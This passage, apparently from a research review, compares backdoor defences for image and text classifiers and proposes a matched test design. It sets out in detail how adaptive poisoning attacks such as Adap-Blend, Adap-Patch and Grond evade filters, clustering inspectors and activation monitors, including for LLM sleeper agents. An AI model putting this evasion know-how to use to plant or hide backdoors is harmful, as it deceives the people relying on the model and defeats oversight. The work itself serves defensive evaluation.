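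For the tuned attack, Haselhorst and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the training and knows the method, but not the defender's prompts. The attacker adds a penalty that pulls the suspect model's activations towards those of the clean public model. Tan and Shokri used a related approach with image classifiers. Haselhorst and colleagues report that the attack couldn't suppress the detection signal without weakening the backdoor.

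That is better evidence than an off-the-shelf attack would give, but the same people designed the defence and ran the attack. They tried one form of attack, with the penalty applied to two sets of prompts that both excluded the trigger. The test set also included a few groups that the researchers specified by hand because they were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain such groups. This is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an unusual combination of conditions, such as a user claiming to work for the federal government and asking for a policy position on redistribution.

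Results for inspectors that monitor a language model's activations while it runs need similar caution. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites controlled tests in which simple classifiers trained on activations detected sleeper agents (language models with a planted conditional behaviour) with an AUROC above 99%. It warns that a backdoor trained against a known classifier may not leave the same signature. Adaptive attackers have defeated activation monitors on large language models, so an AUROC from models that nobody trained to evade the monitor is an upper bound on performance against such attackers, as is the 36 out of 41 for the *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner.

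## Testing each attack against the other kind of defence

In an appendix, Qi, Xie and colleagues also ran Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch against STRIP, Neural Cleanse and a few other defences that don't look for clusters. Together with their results for the clustering defences, these tests show that the best defence depends on the attack.

### Four attacks against SPECTRE, STRIP and Neural Cleanse

The appendix covers the two adapted attacks and two unadapted ones, Blended and BadNets, all on CIFAR-10. The experiments use STRIP both to check triggered images given to the trained model and to remove suspicious images from the training data. SPECTRE also cleans the training data.

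| Attack | SPECTRE: training poison removed | STRIP as cleaner: training poison removed | STRIP as filter: triggered inputs caught | Neural Cleanse: ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Blended | 96.4% | 17.3% | 14.3% | 87.5% |
| Adap-Blend | 6.9% | 0.7% | 7.4% | 72.4% |
| Adap-Patch | 0% | 21.3% | 99.9% | 2.2% |

SPECTRE does far better than the STRIP filter against Blended and far worse against Adap-Patch. Both defences stop BadNets, and neither stops Adap-Blend. A paper could therefore recommend either defence without misreporting its results, depending on whether it tested only Blended or only Adap-Patch alongside BadNets.

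Which defence has the higher average depends on which attacks are included. Over all four attacks, SPECTRE removes 51% of the poison and the STRIP filter catches 55% of the triggered inputs. Without Adap-Patch, the averages are 68% for SPECTRE and 41% for STRIP. Without Blended, they are 36% and 69%. An attacker who can choose will pick the attack that the defence handles worst. In that case SPECTRE removes 0% of the poison and STRIP catches 7.4% of the triggered inputs, so neither defence is robust.

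The two defences also have different false positive rates. SPECTRE discarded 0.2% to 0.5% of the clean training images, whereas Qi, Xie and colleagues set STRIP to flag about 10% of clean images. Flagging 10% of all inputs at random would catch 10% of the triggered ones. STRIP caught 7.4% against Adap-Blend, which is worse than chance, and 14.3% against Blended, which is barely better.

The SPECTRE and filter columns measure different things, but it is possible to put both on the scale of ASR. Suppose a model has an ASR of A without a defence, and a filter catches a share c of the triggered inputs. The attack then succeeds only on inputs that get through the filter and also receive the target label, so the remaining ASR lies between A − c (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of A and 1 − c. The results are:

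| Attack | ASR after SPECTRE and retraining | ASR after the STRIP filter (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.8% | 0% |
| Blended | 5.7% | 75–86% |
| Adap-Blend | 69.0% | 69–77% |
| Adap-Patch | 94.8% | 0.1% or less |

The reversal survives the change of scale, and Adap-Blend comes out as roughly a draw.

Neural Cleanse is an inspector, but its successes and failures here match those of the STRIP filter. It reconstructs a trigger, stamps it on clean images and retrains the model to ignore it. This works against both patch attacks but hardly at all against the two that spread a faint image over the whole picture. For Adap-Blend, the fall from 76.5% to 72.4% is small enough to be noise. A faint overlay touches every pixel, so the smallest change that imitates it may not be unusually small. Two inspectors therefore give different results on two of the four attacks, and knowing that a defence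 is an inspector is little help in predicting which attacks it will stop.

One defence in the appendix, Neural Attention Distillation, reduced ASR substantially for all four attacks. It fine-tunes the suspect model on clean data and then trains the original model to imitate the fine-tuned copy. ASR fell to between 3% and 10% for three attacks and to 19.5% for Adap-Patch. Clean accuracy also fell, from about 92% to between 81% and 83%, which many users would not accept.

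The dataset can also change the order. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, SPECTRE removed all the BadNets poison but none of the poison from plain Blended or TaCT, though it had handled both easily on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE cleans only the class it ranks as most suspicious, so it may have cleaned the wrong one.

### Cleaning the training data or filtering the inputs

STRIP caught 99.9% of Adap-Patch's triggered inputs as a filter but only 21.3% of its poison as a cleaner, probably because the attack uses weaker triggers in training. Each poisoned training image carries one patch at 20% to 50% opacity, while each test image carries two patches at full strength. STRIP detects a trigger only if it still decides the prediction after the image is blended with another, and the training version is often too weak for that.

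The same reasoning may explain why STRIP fails against Adap-Blend in both jobs. Adap-Blend's overlay is only 20% opaque even at test time. An even blend with a clean image reduces this to about 10%, fainter than the 15% the model saw in training. The same blend reduces Adap-Patch's opaque patches to about 50% opacity, but they still activate the backdoor.

If a defender used STRIP as a cleaner against Adap-Patch, about 118 of the 150 payload samples would stay in the training set. Qi, Xie and colleagues don't report the ASR after retraining on what STRIP leaves, but in a separate run Adap-Patch reached an ASR of 83% with only 100 payload samples, so the backdoor would almost certainly survive. So neither defence stops Adap-Patch when both are used as cleaners, and much of STRIP's lead in the first table comes from where it is used in the pipeline.

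That advantage is still useful, because an attacker who weakens the trigger in training must compensate at test time, when the filter checks inputs. However, the filter rejects 10% of ordinary inputs for as long as the system runs, whereas a cleaner discards some training data only once. A comparison that lists only detection rates omits this difference.

Qi, Xie and colleagues conclude that adapting the attacks to clustering did not make them easier for other defences to stop. Their comparison is sound for Adap-Blend and Blended, which use the same overlay, but weaker for Adap-Patch and BadNets, which use different patches. They built a proper control for Adap-Patch, called K-trigger, which uses the same triggers without the correctly labelled samples. SPECTRE removed 94.7% of K-trigger's poison and none of Adap-Patch's, so the correctly labelled samples hide the poison. They tested K-trigger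 only against the clustering defences, so there is no STRIP result for it.

### Clustering defences against sentence-level triggers

The papers that introduced the text attacks Hidden Killer and StyleBkd tested no defence that looks inside the model. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) supplied the missing results in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*. They argue that earlier work made unfair comparisons because it mixed up three situations, in which the attacker releases a dataset, a general pre-trained model or a model already fine-tuned for a task. They also released OpenBackdoor, a toolkit with 12 attacks and 5 defences.

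Their own defence, CUBE, cleans a suspect dataset in three steps:

1. Train a language model on the suspect data and collect its internal representation of every sample.
2. Compress the representations to ten dimensions and group them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without needing to know how many there are.
3. For each label, keep the largest cluster and discard everything else.

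Cui and colleagues then train the final model, a BERT classifier, on what remains. They poisoned 10% of the training data in each test and ran the filters as training-data cleaners too, so every defence did the same job. An "oracle" row gives the ASR after removing exactly the poisoned samples, which is the best any cleaner could hope for. The table shows the ASR that remained:

| Dataset and trigger | No defence | ONION | STRIP | CUBE | Oracle |
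|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentence structure | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| SST-2, style | 77.3% | 83.4% | 83.5% | 22.4% | 29.0% |
| Hate speech, sentence structure | 98.2% | 97.1% | 99.3% | 10.5% | 7.7% |
| Hate speech, style | 70.4% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| AG's News, sentence structure | 98.1% | 93.4% | 99.2% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| AG's News, style | 82.2% | 80.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
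| Hate speech, rare words | 99.8% | 43.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 7.8% |

In five of the six tests with sentence-level triggers, CUBE came within three points of the oracle or did better. In the sixth, which used sentence structure as the trigger on SST-2, it removed about three quarters of the ASR that the backdoor had added. This is direct evidence that steps which raise the ASR also make the poison easier to find in the activations, as the design of the two attacks implied.

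The order reverses in the last row, where CUBE did nothing against rare words, the simplest trigger, on the hate-speech data, while ONION more than halved the ASR. This result does not fit Cui and colleagues' summary that CUBE brings ASR nearly down to the oracle's level. The cause may be an unlucky clustering, since CUBE did well against rare words on the other two datasets, with an ASR of 15.9% on SST-2 and 0.7% on AG's News.

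The comparison is also uneven. Sentence-level triggers break the assumption behind ONION, but no attack in the table was adapted to CUBE. Cui and colleagues chose RoBERTa for the clustering step because it coped better with these same triggers, so CUBE was partly tuned to the test. They did not try an attack like Adap-Blend, which for text might mean adding correctly labelled sentences with the trigger structure. An attacker could also exploit step 3. AG's News has four equal classes, so an attacker who relabelled 30% of the training articles as the target class, Hidden Killer's higher rate, would supply more than half of the articles with that label. If the poisoned articles formed a single cluster, CUBE would keep them and discard the clean ones.

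The filters did no better in their usual position, in front of a finished model. STRIP let through at least 93% of the inputs with sentence-level triggers on all three datasets, and 94% of the rare-word inputs on SST-2. STRIP's poor results in *BadActs* are therefore probably due to the method being a bad fit for text rather than to a badly run baseline, unless both studies used the same faulty code. RAP appeared to cut the ASR for sentence-structure triggers on SST-2 to 31.6%, but in the detection results it let through 97% of the same inputs, which would leave the ASR above 80%, so one of the two figures must be wrong. RAP did lower the ASR on AG's News, but it also rejected about three quarters of the clean articles.

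The oracle row gives another reason to doubt Shen and colleagues' figures for style triggers. They reported that a clean BERT model gave the target label to at least 80% of the rewritten sentences, but Cui and colleagues' oracle models, trained only on clean data, did so for 29% on SST-2 and 5% on AG's News. The rewrites may have differed, but the gap is very large.

### An early common test bench

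The same kind of reversal had appeared in images before Adap-Blend existed. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe their platform, *TrojanZoo*, as the first open-source platform for evaluating backdoor attacks and defences. It covers 8 attacks and 14 defences, all for image classifiers. The attacker supplies a pre-trained model and so controls its training, and is therefore stronger than the data poisoner in Qi, Xie and colleagues' experiments.

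Pang and colleagues made ten backdoored models per attack. They set STRIP to flag 5% of clean inputs, and the usual threshold of 2 applies to Neural Cleanse's anomaly index. These are the results on CIFAR-10 for seven of the attacks:

| Attack | What distinguishes it | STRIP: triggered inputs caught | Neural Cleanse: anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | fixed patch | 7% | 3.08 |
| ABE | training hides the trigger in the activations | 7% | 2.67 |
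| TrojanNN | optimised patch pattern | 13% | 2.69 |
| Targeted Backdoor | trigger works in any position | 27% | 2.44 |
| Reflection Backdoor | trigger imitates a reflection | 34% | 2.48 |
| Latent Backdoor | survives later fine-tuning | 91% | 2.12 |
| IMC | optimises trigger and model together | 99% | 1.66 |

The two columns rank the attacks in almost exactly opposite order, and the attacks that STRIP catches most easily score lowest on Neural Cleanse's anomaly index. The index varied by 0.2 to 0.65 between models, so neighbouring rows could swap places, but the contrast between BadNets and IMC is clear. According to Pang and colleagues, STRIP catches Latent Backdoor and IMC easily because their triggers dominate a blended image, which is what STRIP is designed to detect. They suggest that IMC evades most inspectors because it distorts the model very little.

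This does not fit well with Qi, Xie and colleagues' results, in which STRIP and Neural Cleanse succeeded and failed together. Their attacks differed mainly in the kind of trigger, a patch or a faint overlay, while most of those in *TrojanZoo* use small triggers and differ in how the attacker trains the model. The STRIP figures for BadNets, which uses a plain patch, also conflict, at 100% in one study and 7% in the other. The studies used different networks, triggers and false-alarm rates, though the difference between a 5% and a 10% false-alarm rate seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

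The *TrojanZoo* grid also has a gap, because the evaluation covers only 12 of the platform's 14 defences and omits Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures. The experiments therefore never test ABE, the attack designed to hide in the activations, against the defences it was meant to beat.

### One attack against both sides

Some attacks in the results so far, such as Adap-Blend, already get past a filter and an inspector at once. STRIP, SPECTRE and Neural Cleanse all failed against one fixed version of Adap-Blend that nobody had tuned to STRIP or Neural Cleanse. STRIP and Neural Cleanse also failed against plain Blended, so the adaptation explains only Adap-Blend's success against the clustering defences.

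The eighth *TrojanZoo* attack, the Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor, also evaded both STRIP and Neural Cleanse. It adds a small module to the network that recognises the trigger and overwrites the prediction. STRIP caught 10% of its triggered inputs, and Neural Cleanse gave it an anomaly index of 0.04. But anyone who compares the network's structure with the expected one can find the extra module, and slight changes to the input or the model usually break the attack.

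A defender who ran SPECTRE on the training data and then used STRIP as a filter would probably stop three of the four attacks in the first table, because each defence stops attacks that the other misses. Adap-Blend would still get through. Pang and colleagues recommend research on combined defences but tested single ones.

Pang and colleagues adapted IMC to four defences, including STRIP and the inspector ABS. For STRIP, they retrained the model on images with faint triggers and correct labels, so that only a strong trigger worked and STRIP's image blending disabled it. With a 6×6-pixel trigger, this lowered STRIP's detection rate by more than 85 percentage points. For ABS, they added the inspector's cost function to the training loss. Tuning attacks to both kinds of defence was rare at the time, but each attack targeted only one defence. They don't report whether the version tuned to STRIP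 still evades Neural Cleanse, or whether the version tuned to ABS evades STRIP. The results support their conclusion that adapted attacks can evade most individual defences, but leave open whether one model could evade several.

*TED-LaST* puts several defences in front of the same adapted attacks. It extends an earlier detector, TED, that follows each input through the layers of a network. At layer l, TED sorts a set of reference samples by their distance from the input and records K_l, the position of the first one that belongs to the class the model finally predicts. When a clean picture of a car passes through, another car is usually near the top of the list. When a picture of a cat carries a trigger for "car", the first car may be far down the list in the early layers and reach the top only near the end. The total movement is

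CTD(x) = Σ |K_{l+1}(x) − K_l(x)|

With invented numbers, a triggered input's positions of 60, 35, 12 and 1 change by a total of 59, while a clean input's positions of 4, 2, 1 and 1 change by a total of 3. TED looks for unusual sequences of positions across all classes together. TED-LaST trains a separate detector for each predicted class, gives more weight to layers that separate that class well, and needs 200 clean samples per class on CIFAR-10.

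The paper reports precision and F1 scores. Converted into the share of triggered inputs caught, with roughly 5% to 8% of clean inputs flagged by mistake, the CIFAR-10 results for the two attacks are:

| Detector | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 4% | 1% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0% |
| TeCo | 50% | 1% |
| TED | 57% | 70% |
| TED-LaST | 93% | 91% |

In the *TED-LaST* experiments, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch both defeated STRIP and the clustering defence SCAn, so on these figures Adap-Patch also beats both kinds of defence. This contradicts the 99.9% that Qi, Xie and colleagues measured for STRIP against Adap-Patch. A different choice of patches at test time might explain the contradiction, because they found that STRIP's success against Adap-Patch depends heavily on that choice. STRIP did work in the *TED-LaST* experiments against a plain square trigger, catching 99% of inputs that contained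 it.

The new detector's own results warrant the usual caution. Its developers also built attacks that combine correctly labelled samples and partial triggers with a trigger whose target class depends on the input. TED-LaST still caught about 80% of inputs in its worst CIFAR-10 case. These attacks break assumptions behind the older detectors, but none trains the model to keep K_l steady from layer to layer, which is what an attacker who had read the paper would try.

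Some of the combined attacks may also have been too easy to detect. The version that uses only correctly labelled samples and partial triggers has the same ingredients as Adap-Blend, yet SCAn caught about half of its inputs and none of Adap-Blend's. The combined version poisoned 1% of the data, more than three times Adap-Blend's standard share of payload samples, which may have made it easier to detect. The models' clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also conspicuously low, at 78% to 86% compared with about 92% for the same architecture in Qi, Xie and colleagues' experiments, though different training settings could account for some of the gap.

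Abad and colleagues divide defences by whether they examine inputs, activations or weights. An attack that was stealthy in all three would be the most serious test of any comparison, and Grond's developers claim to have built one. Abad and colleagues did not include it among the five attacks they ran. Checking such a claim requires testing a filter, an activation inspector and a weight inspector on the same backdoored model, fixed in advance. If the attacker retrains the model before each defence, as Pang and colleagues did with IMC, the test can show that each defence is beatable, but not that a single backdoor beats them all.

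## Designing a matched test

Uneven tests can rank two defences in the wrong order, so researchers must decide in advance what the attackers can do and how hard they may try. Suppose, for example, that a company trains a BERT classifier on film reviews collected from the web and must choose between ONION, a filter that deletes odd words, and CUBE, an inspector that clusters the training data and keeps only the largest cluster for each label. The data are the 6,920 training sentences of SST-2.

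### One threat model

The attacker might control some of the training data, the whole training run, the finished weights or the inputs at test time. Cui and colleagues separate three situations in which these powers differ. Someone who releases a dataset can change its samples but doesn't know which model the victim will train on them, or how. Someone who releases a general pre-trained model controls its training but has no data for the victim's task. Someone who releases a model already fine-tuned for the task may have both the task data and full control of the training.

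The situation determines which defences can be tested. A filter works in all three situations, but CUBE can be included in the film-review test only because the company does its own training.

It seems better to copy the situation in which people will use the defences, and to leave out any attack that needs more control than that situation allows. There is a case for always testing against the strongest attacker, since anyone who controls training can also poison data, and a defence that survives that attacker should therefore survive a poisoner too. But a defence that fails against the stronger attacker may still be good enough against a poisoner, and a company that trains its own models would then reject it for no good reason.

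Large comparisons often don't hold the attacker fixed. Abad and colleagues say they follow no specific threat model in their experiments because each defence has its own assumptions. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured the traces that ten image attacks leave in the inputs, activations and weights. These range from BadNets, which needs only poisoned data, to DFBA, which writes a backdoor directly into the weights. They ran each attack in its intended setting and warn readers against treating the results as a ranking. That is reasonable for a study of traces, but a ranking of defences needs the same attacker throughout.

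If the attacker supplies a model, the threat model should also state whether the victim trains it further. Cui and colleagues planted six backdoors in BERT using SST-2 and then fine-tuned the models on IMDB, a larger set of longer film reviews. ASR was between 90% and 100% before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it was 10% to 20% for three of the attacks and 61% to 93% for the others. Researchers who ran a defence after that step without first measuring ASR again would credit the defence with the reduction caused by fine-tuning.

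The attacker's knowledge also has to be the same for both defences, whether it covers only the type of defence, its code, or even its thresholds. Knowing the code is a realistic assumption for published defences, since about 80% of the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed come with source code. Thresholds usually depend on the defender's private clean data, though an attacker with similar data can estimate them. For the film-review test, a sensible choice is an attacker who has the code of both ONION and CUBE but not the company's validation data.

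### Four attacks against four defences

The test needs an off-the-shelf attack, one adapted to the filter, one adapted to the inspector and one adapted to both. Each attack is run against no defence, the filter alone, the inspector alone, and both together. In the film-review test, the off-the-shelf attack could use a rare word as its trigger, and the attack on ONION could use a sentence structure. The attack on CUBE could keep the rare word and add correctly labelled reviews that contain it, as Adap-Blend does with images. The attack on both would use the sentence structure and the correctly labelled reviews.

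| Attack | No defence | ONION | CUBE | CUBE, then ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf | strength of the plain backdoor | easy case | easy case | easy case |
| Adapted to ONION | ASR lost by hiding from ONION | hard case | side effect on CUBE | whether CUBE makes up for ONION |
| Adapted to CUBE | ASR lost by hiding from CUBE | side effect on ONION | hard case | whether ONION makes up for CUBE |
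| Adapted to both | ASR lost by hiding from both | price of the compromise | price of the compromise | hard case |

Researchers may be tempted to leave out the attack adapted to both defences because it takes the most effort, but without it the pair can look much stronger than it is. CUBE usually removes sentences with an unusual structure, and ONION deletes rare words, so each defence would catch the attack built for the other. Only an attack that combines both adaptations tests the pair properly. The attacker must also use the same poisoned dataset in all four columns, so that every defence faces the same backdoor.

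Simple attacks are also worth keeping in the test, because a defence that survives a sophisticated attack may still fail against a crude one. For example, Abad and colleagues found that Compatibility Clustering, which cleans data before training, left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100.

In the last column, the company cleans its data with CUBE, trains on what remains and filters the model's inputs with ONION. ONION doesn't use the suspect model, so its threshold can stay the same. If the company used STRIP instead, it would have to set the threshold again, because the retrained model gives different predictions.

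The grid should name one particular inspector. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) tested Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10 against CLP and RNP, which both prune suspicious neurons. ASR was 99.6% after CLP and 1.6% after RNP. A result for one inspector is therefore weak evidence about others, even closely related ones. However, adding a second inspector increases the grid from 16 cells to 64. With n defences, there are 2ⁿ combinations to run and 2ⁿ combinations for an attacker to adapt to, so the grid has 4ⁿ cells.

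Researchers also have to choose how closely to adapt each attack to the defence. Attacks that break a defence's assumptions take less work because they often exist already, but attacks tuned to the defence give a tighter estimate of its robustness. A fair compromise is to start with an assumption-breaking attack against each defence, then tune both attacks for the same number of trials.

An attack called Grond comes closest to the bottom row of the grid. Xu and Koffas designed it to be hard to find in the inputs, the activations and the weights, and assumed an attacker who controls training. It works in three steps:

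1. Train an ordinary model and use it to compute one faint pattern that pushes any image towards the target class.
2. Add the pattern to some training images of the target class and leave their labels alone, so that no image has a wrong label.
3. After every pass over the data, estimate how strongly each channel (a group of neurons) can amplify its input. Replace the weights of any channel far above its layer's average with the layer's mean.

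Grond's third step gradually spreads the backdoor across the network. It uses the same measure as CLP, so Grond is nearly tuned against that defence. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Grond's attack success rate was still 87.9% after CLP and averaged 91.7% over four pruning defences. Xu and Koffas report that it also got past two input filters and five inspectors.

Later measurements make the claim of all-round stealth look too strong. Tajalli and colleagues, who include the Grond paper's first author, found that Grond leaves only small traces in the weights. But its silhouette score on CIFAR-10 at 5% poison was 0.44, not far below the 0.51 of plain BadNets, and they rate the image changes such attacks make as large.

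Grond also outperforms the older attacks partly because of its threat model, which lets the attacker change the model's weights, while Adap-Blend's attacker can only add samples. Xu and Koffas also ran a fairer comparison. They added Grond's weight-resetting step to other attacks, and most of those became harder to remove.

### An equal budget

Papers currently test filters and inspectors against attacks that poison very different amounts of data. Hidden Killer poisons 20% to 30% of the training data (about 1,400 sentences of SST-2 at the lower rate), whereas Qi, Xie and colleagues mislabel 150 images, or 0.3% of CIFAR-10, in their Adap-Blend attack. A paper that tested a filter with Hidden Killer and an inspector with Adap-Blend would give the filter's attacker nine times as many poisoned samples and 67 times the share of the data. Abad and colleagues found that defence papers most often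 use 1% or 5%, so neither rate is typical.

Giving both attacks the same rate doesn't solve this. At 0.3%, Hidden Killer would have 21 sentences of SST-2 to work with, which may be too few, and Adap-Blend already becomes easy to find at about 2%. Tajalli and colleagues show how much the choice matters on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | ASR, 5% poisoned | ASR, 0.3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% |
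| Blended | 99.8% | 94.8% |
| Grond | 92.9% | 76.6% |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9% | 87.9% |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1% | 92.2% |

At a 5% poisoning rate, the two attacks adapted to clustering seem only partly effective, perhaps because the extra correctly labelled samples teach the model to ignore the trigger. At 0.3%, Grond is the weakest attack. It is fairer to give all attackers the same maximum rate and let them choose any rate up to it. Attacks that don't change labels need this freedom anyway, because they can poison only the target class, which is 1% of the data in CIFAR-100.

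An attack's exact settings matter as well as its poisoning rate. Xu and Koffas also ran Adap-Blend with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, on the same type of network, and measured an ASR of 99.7%, compared with 53.9% in the table. The two teams may have used different numbers of correctly labelled samples. A report of a matched test should include all such settings, since readers can't otherwise tell which version of the attack a defence has stopped.

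It isn't obvious what counts as a poisoned sample. Adap-Blend adds its trigger to 300 images and Adap-Patch to 450, but each mislabels only 150 of them. Qi, Xie and colleagues count only the mislabelled images, arguing that the others can't plant a backdoor by themselves. That count makes sense for judging how visible the poison is, but less sense for measuring the attacker's effort, because the attacker has to get every altered image into the training set. The ceiling should cover all altered samples, and the report should list the mislabelled ones separately.

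Attackers given the same number of tuning trials may use very different amounts of computation. Checking a new trigger against ONION takes a few perplexity measurements per sentence, while checking one against CUBE requires training a model, clustering the data and training again. Giving both attackers equal computation instead would allow far more trials against ONION. Researchers can limit both trials and computation, and stop an attacker who reaches either limit.

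The test should also set how much each defence is tuned. Abad and colleagues ran all 15 defences in their experiments with default settings, which they call the only fair and realistic option, though they concede that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. Defaults are practical with that many defences, but developers choose defaults that suit their own datasets, and most of the defences gave very uneven results when the dataset changed. With only two defences to compare, equal tuning, which Abad and colleagues' guidelines also accept, seems worth the trouble.

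Researcher time is the hardest part to equalise. A team can log its hours and spend as many on breaking ONION as on breaking CUBE. It can't easily correct for the years of published work behind some attacks, or for its own preference if it developed one of the defences. Having an outside team design the attacks would help reduce the effect of that preference.

### A backdoor that still works

An attacker can evade almost any defence with a backdoor that barely works. For example, Tajalli and colleagues tested BppAttack, which uses small changes in colour depth as its trigger. With 0.3% of Imagenette poisoned, it left the smallest traces of any attack on that dataset by two of their measures, one for activations and one for weights, but its attack success rate was only 1%.

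A matched test needs a minimum attack success rate (ASR) that researchers check before running any defence. Tajalli and colleagues flag attacks below 60%. A much stricter limit would exclude attacks that clearly matter. At 80%, Adap-Blend would qualify in only one of the five combinations of dataset and network that Qi, Xie and colleagues report. For text, the minimum should apply to ASRD, the gain in ASR over a clean model.

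The test should also limit lost clean accuracy, because a victim is likely to notice a poor model and discard it. Under Hidden Killer's limit of two points, WaNet would pass on CIFAR-10, where Tajalli and colleagues measured 93.4% against 94.7% for a clean model, but fail on CIFAR-100, where it got 66.8% against 73.3%.

The minimum has to hold for the trigger that the attacker uses at test time. Qi, Xie and colleagues trained a model with Adap-Patch and then tried different test triggers against STRIP, which they set to flag 10% of clean images. The last column is calculated from their figures and is a range because they don't report how many of the inputs that STRIP caught would otherwise have succeeded.

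| Trigger at test time | ASR, no filter | Triggered inputs caught | ASR after STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patches at full strength | 97.5% | 99.0% | 0–1% |
| A different pair of patches | 86.5% | 70.0% | 17–30% |
| The first pair, made fainter | 59.7% | 35.0% | 25–60% |
| One patch | 25.6% | 5.3% | 20–26% |

The single patch looks best by detection rate alone, because STRIP flagged its triggered images less often than clean ones, but it would work about a quarter of the time in practice. After filtering, the fainter pair does at least about as much damage as the single patch, and possibly far more, yet a minimum attack success rate of 60% would exclude it by 0.3 points.

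That is an argument for marking weak attacks and keeping them in the results. Tajalli and colleagues recommend treating them as a separate group for a similar reason. A spammer who can send thousands of messages may be satisfied with an attack success rate of 25%, whereas an attacker who gets one attempt at a street sign would not.

### An unadapted twin for each adapted attack

When an adapted attack gets past a defence, its trigger might have done so without the adaptation, as the plain Blended attack did against STRIP. Comparing the adapted attack with a control that differs only in lacking the adaptation can show whether the adaptation was responsible.

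K-trigger, which is Adap-Patch without the correctly labelled samples, is a good model. Qi, Xie and colleagues ran it against all four clustering defences, and the lower rows show the share of the poison that each one removed:

| | K-trigger | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, no defence | 100% | 98.8% |
| Spectral Signatures | 62.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 92.0% | 0% |
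| SPECTRE | 94.7% | 0% |

The correctly labelled samples lower the ASR by about one point and completely defeat SCAn and SPECTRE. Activation Clustering found nothing with or without them, so its failure can't be attributed to them. Plain Blended is a less closely matched control for Adap-Blend, which also weakens and varies the overlaid picture during training. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effect of the altered overlay with that of the correctly labelled samples.

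Qi, Xie and colleagues ran a second control for the size of the budget. Adap-Blend alters 300 images in all, so they gave the unadapted attacks 300 mislabelled images instead of 150. Here are four of the attacks, with the share of the poison removed at 150 and then at 300:

| Attack | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 0% → 85.3% | 0% → 94.7% | 96.4% → 98.7% |
| Dynamic | 30.6% → 95.7% | 62.9% → 96.3% | 99.8% → 100% |
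| CL | 33.3% → 100% | 66.7% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| ISSBA | 0% → 0% | 91.8% → 97.0% | 100% → 99.7% |

The conclusion that the unadapted attacks still fail is true against SCAn and SPECTRE, but ISSBA kept all its poison against Activation Clustering and 81% of it against Spectral Signatures. More surprisingly, how well a defence appears to work depends heavily on the budget. Activation Clustering looks useless against Blended with 150 mislabelled images, but removes 85% of the poison with 300.

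This control also biases the comparison. As the researchers acknowledge, more mislabelled images make an attack easier to find, so the control puts the unadapted attacks at a disadvantage. Matching only the mislabelled images gives the adapted attack extra samples. The researchers ran both versions, which shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice, but they didn't run a control with 450 images, the number that Adap-Patch alters.

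Attacks that evade filters also need a matched control, meaning a version of the attack without the evasive change. BadPre evaded ONION by putting two trigger words side by side, so its single-word version can serve as the control. For a sentence-structure trigger, a reasonable control would poison the same sentences at the same rate but insert a rare word instead of rewriting them. Every control should also be tested against every defence in the grid, whereas K-trigger was tested only against inspectors.

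The film-review test needs no extra attacks to serve as twins, because all four attacks start from the same rare-word backdoor and each adaptation is a separate change, either a new kind of trigger or extra reviews with correct labels. The off-the-shelf attack is the twin of each attack with a single adaptation, and those two are the twins of the attack on both defences. The drawback is that the best attack on CUBE may not start from a rare word, so building every attack from one base could make some weaker than they need to be. If researchers find a much stronger attack outside this scheme, they should use it and build a separate twin for it.

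### Who moves last

The side that moves last has an advantage because it can respond to what the other has done. In the film-review example, the attacker poisons the reviews, the company cleans its data and trains a model, and then the attacker sends inputs. The attacker can't change the poison after training, but can still choose which trigger to send. In the STRIP results above, the attacker used this choice to raise the ASR behind the filter from at most 1% to between 25% and 60% without changing the model. The company can respond by changing the filter at any time. CUBE runs before the attacker's final move, so the order of moves affects it differently from STRIP.

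One option is to freeze both defences and let the attacker tune against them. This suits published defences, whose code the attacker can study indefinitely, and it gives a cautious estimate of robustness. Its weakness is that real defenders respond to attacks.

The other option is to keep the attack fixed and let the defender choose. Xu and Koffas note that recent defences can remove Adap-Blend, and in their own tests on CIFAR-10 a fine-tuning defence called FST cut its ASR from 99.7% to 1.2%. But FST left Grond with an ASR of 99.9%. The comparison is imperfect because Grond's attacker has more control. Still, FST's result against Adap-Blend, which wasn't designed with FST in mind, was a poor guide to its result against the newer attack.

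Letting the attacker move last, except for a limited reply from the defender, seems the better default. The defender may reset thresholds using clean data, which a real defender would do anyway and which needs no knowledge of the attack. The defender is not allowed to try several settings and keep the one that catches the most poison, because a real defender doesn't know which samples are poisoned.

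Qi, Xie and colleagues told SPECTRE how much poison to expect, which goes beyond letting a defence respond to the attack. In a comparison between a filter and an inspector, this kind of help would favour the inspector unless the filter received something of equal value.

If it is unclear whether the attacker or the defender would adapt last, researchers can report results for both orders. Letting the attacker go last gives a low estimate of each defence's robustness, and letting the defender go last gives a high one. If the defences rank the same in both orders, the ranking doesn't depend on who reacts faster.

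### If budgets cannot be equated

A sceptic could still doubt that equal budgets are meaningful. ONION and CUBE work so differently that a hundred trials against one may test it no more thoroughly than ten test the other. An attacker can beat ONION with hardly any tuning by using a trigger with no odd words, whereas beating a clustering defence took a research project. The sceptic would conclude that researchers can define "equal effort" to get the ranking they want.

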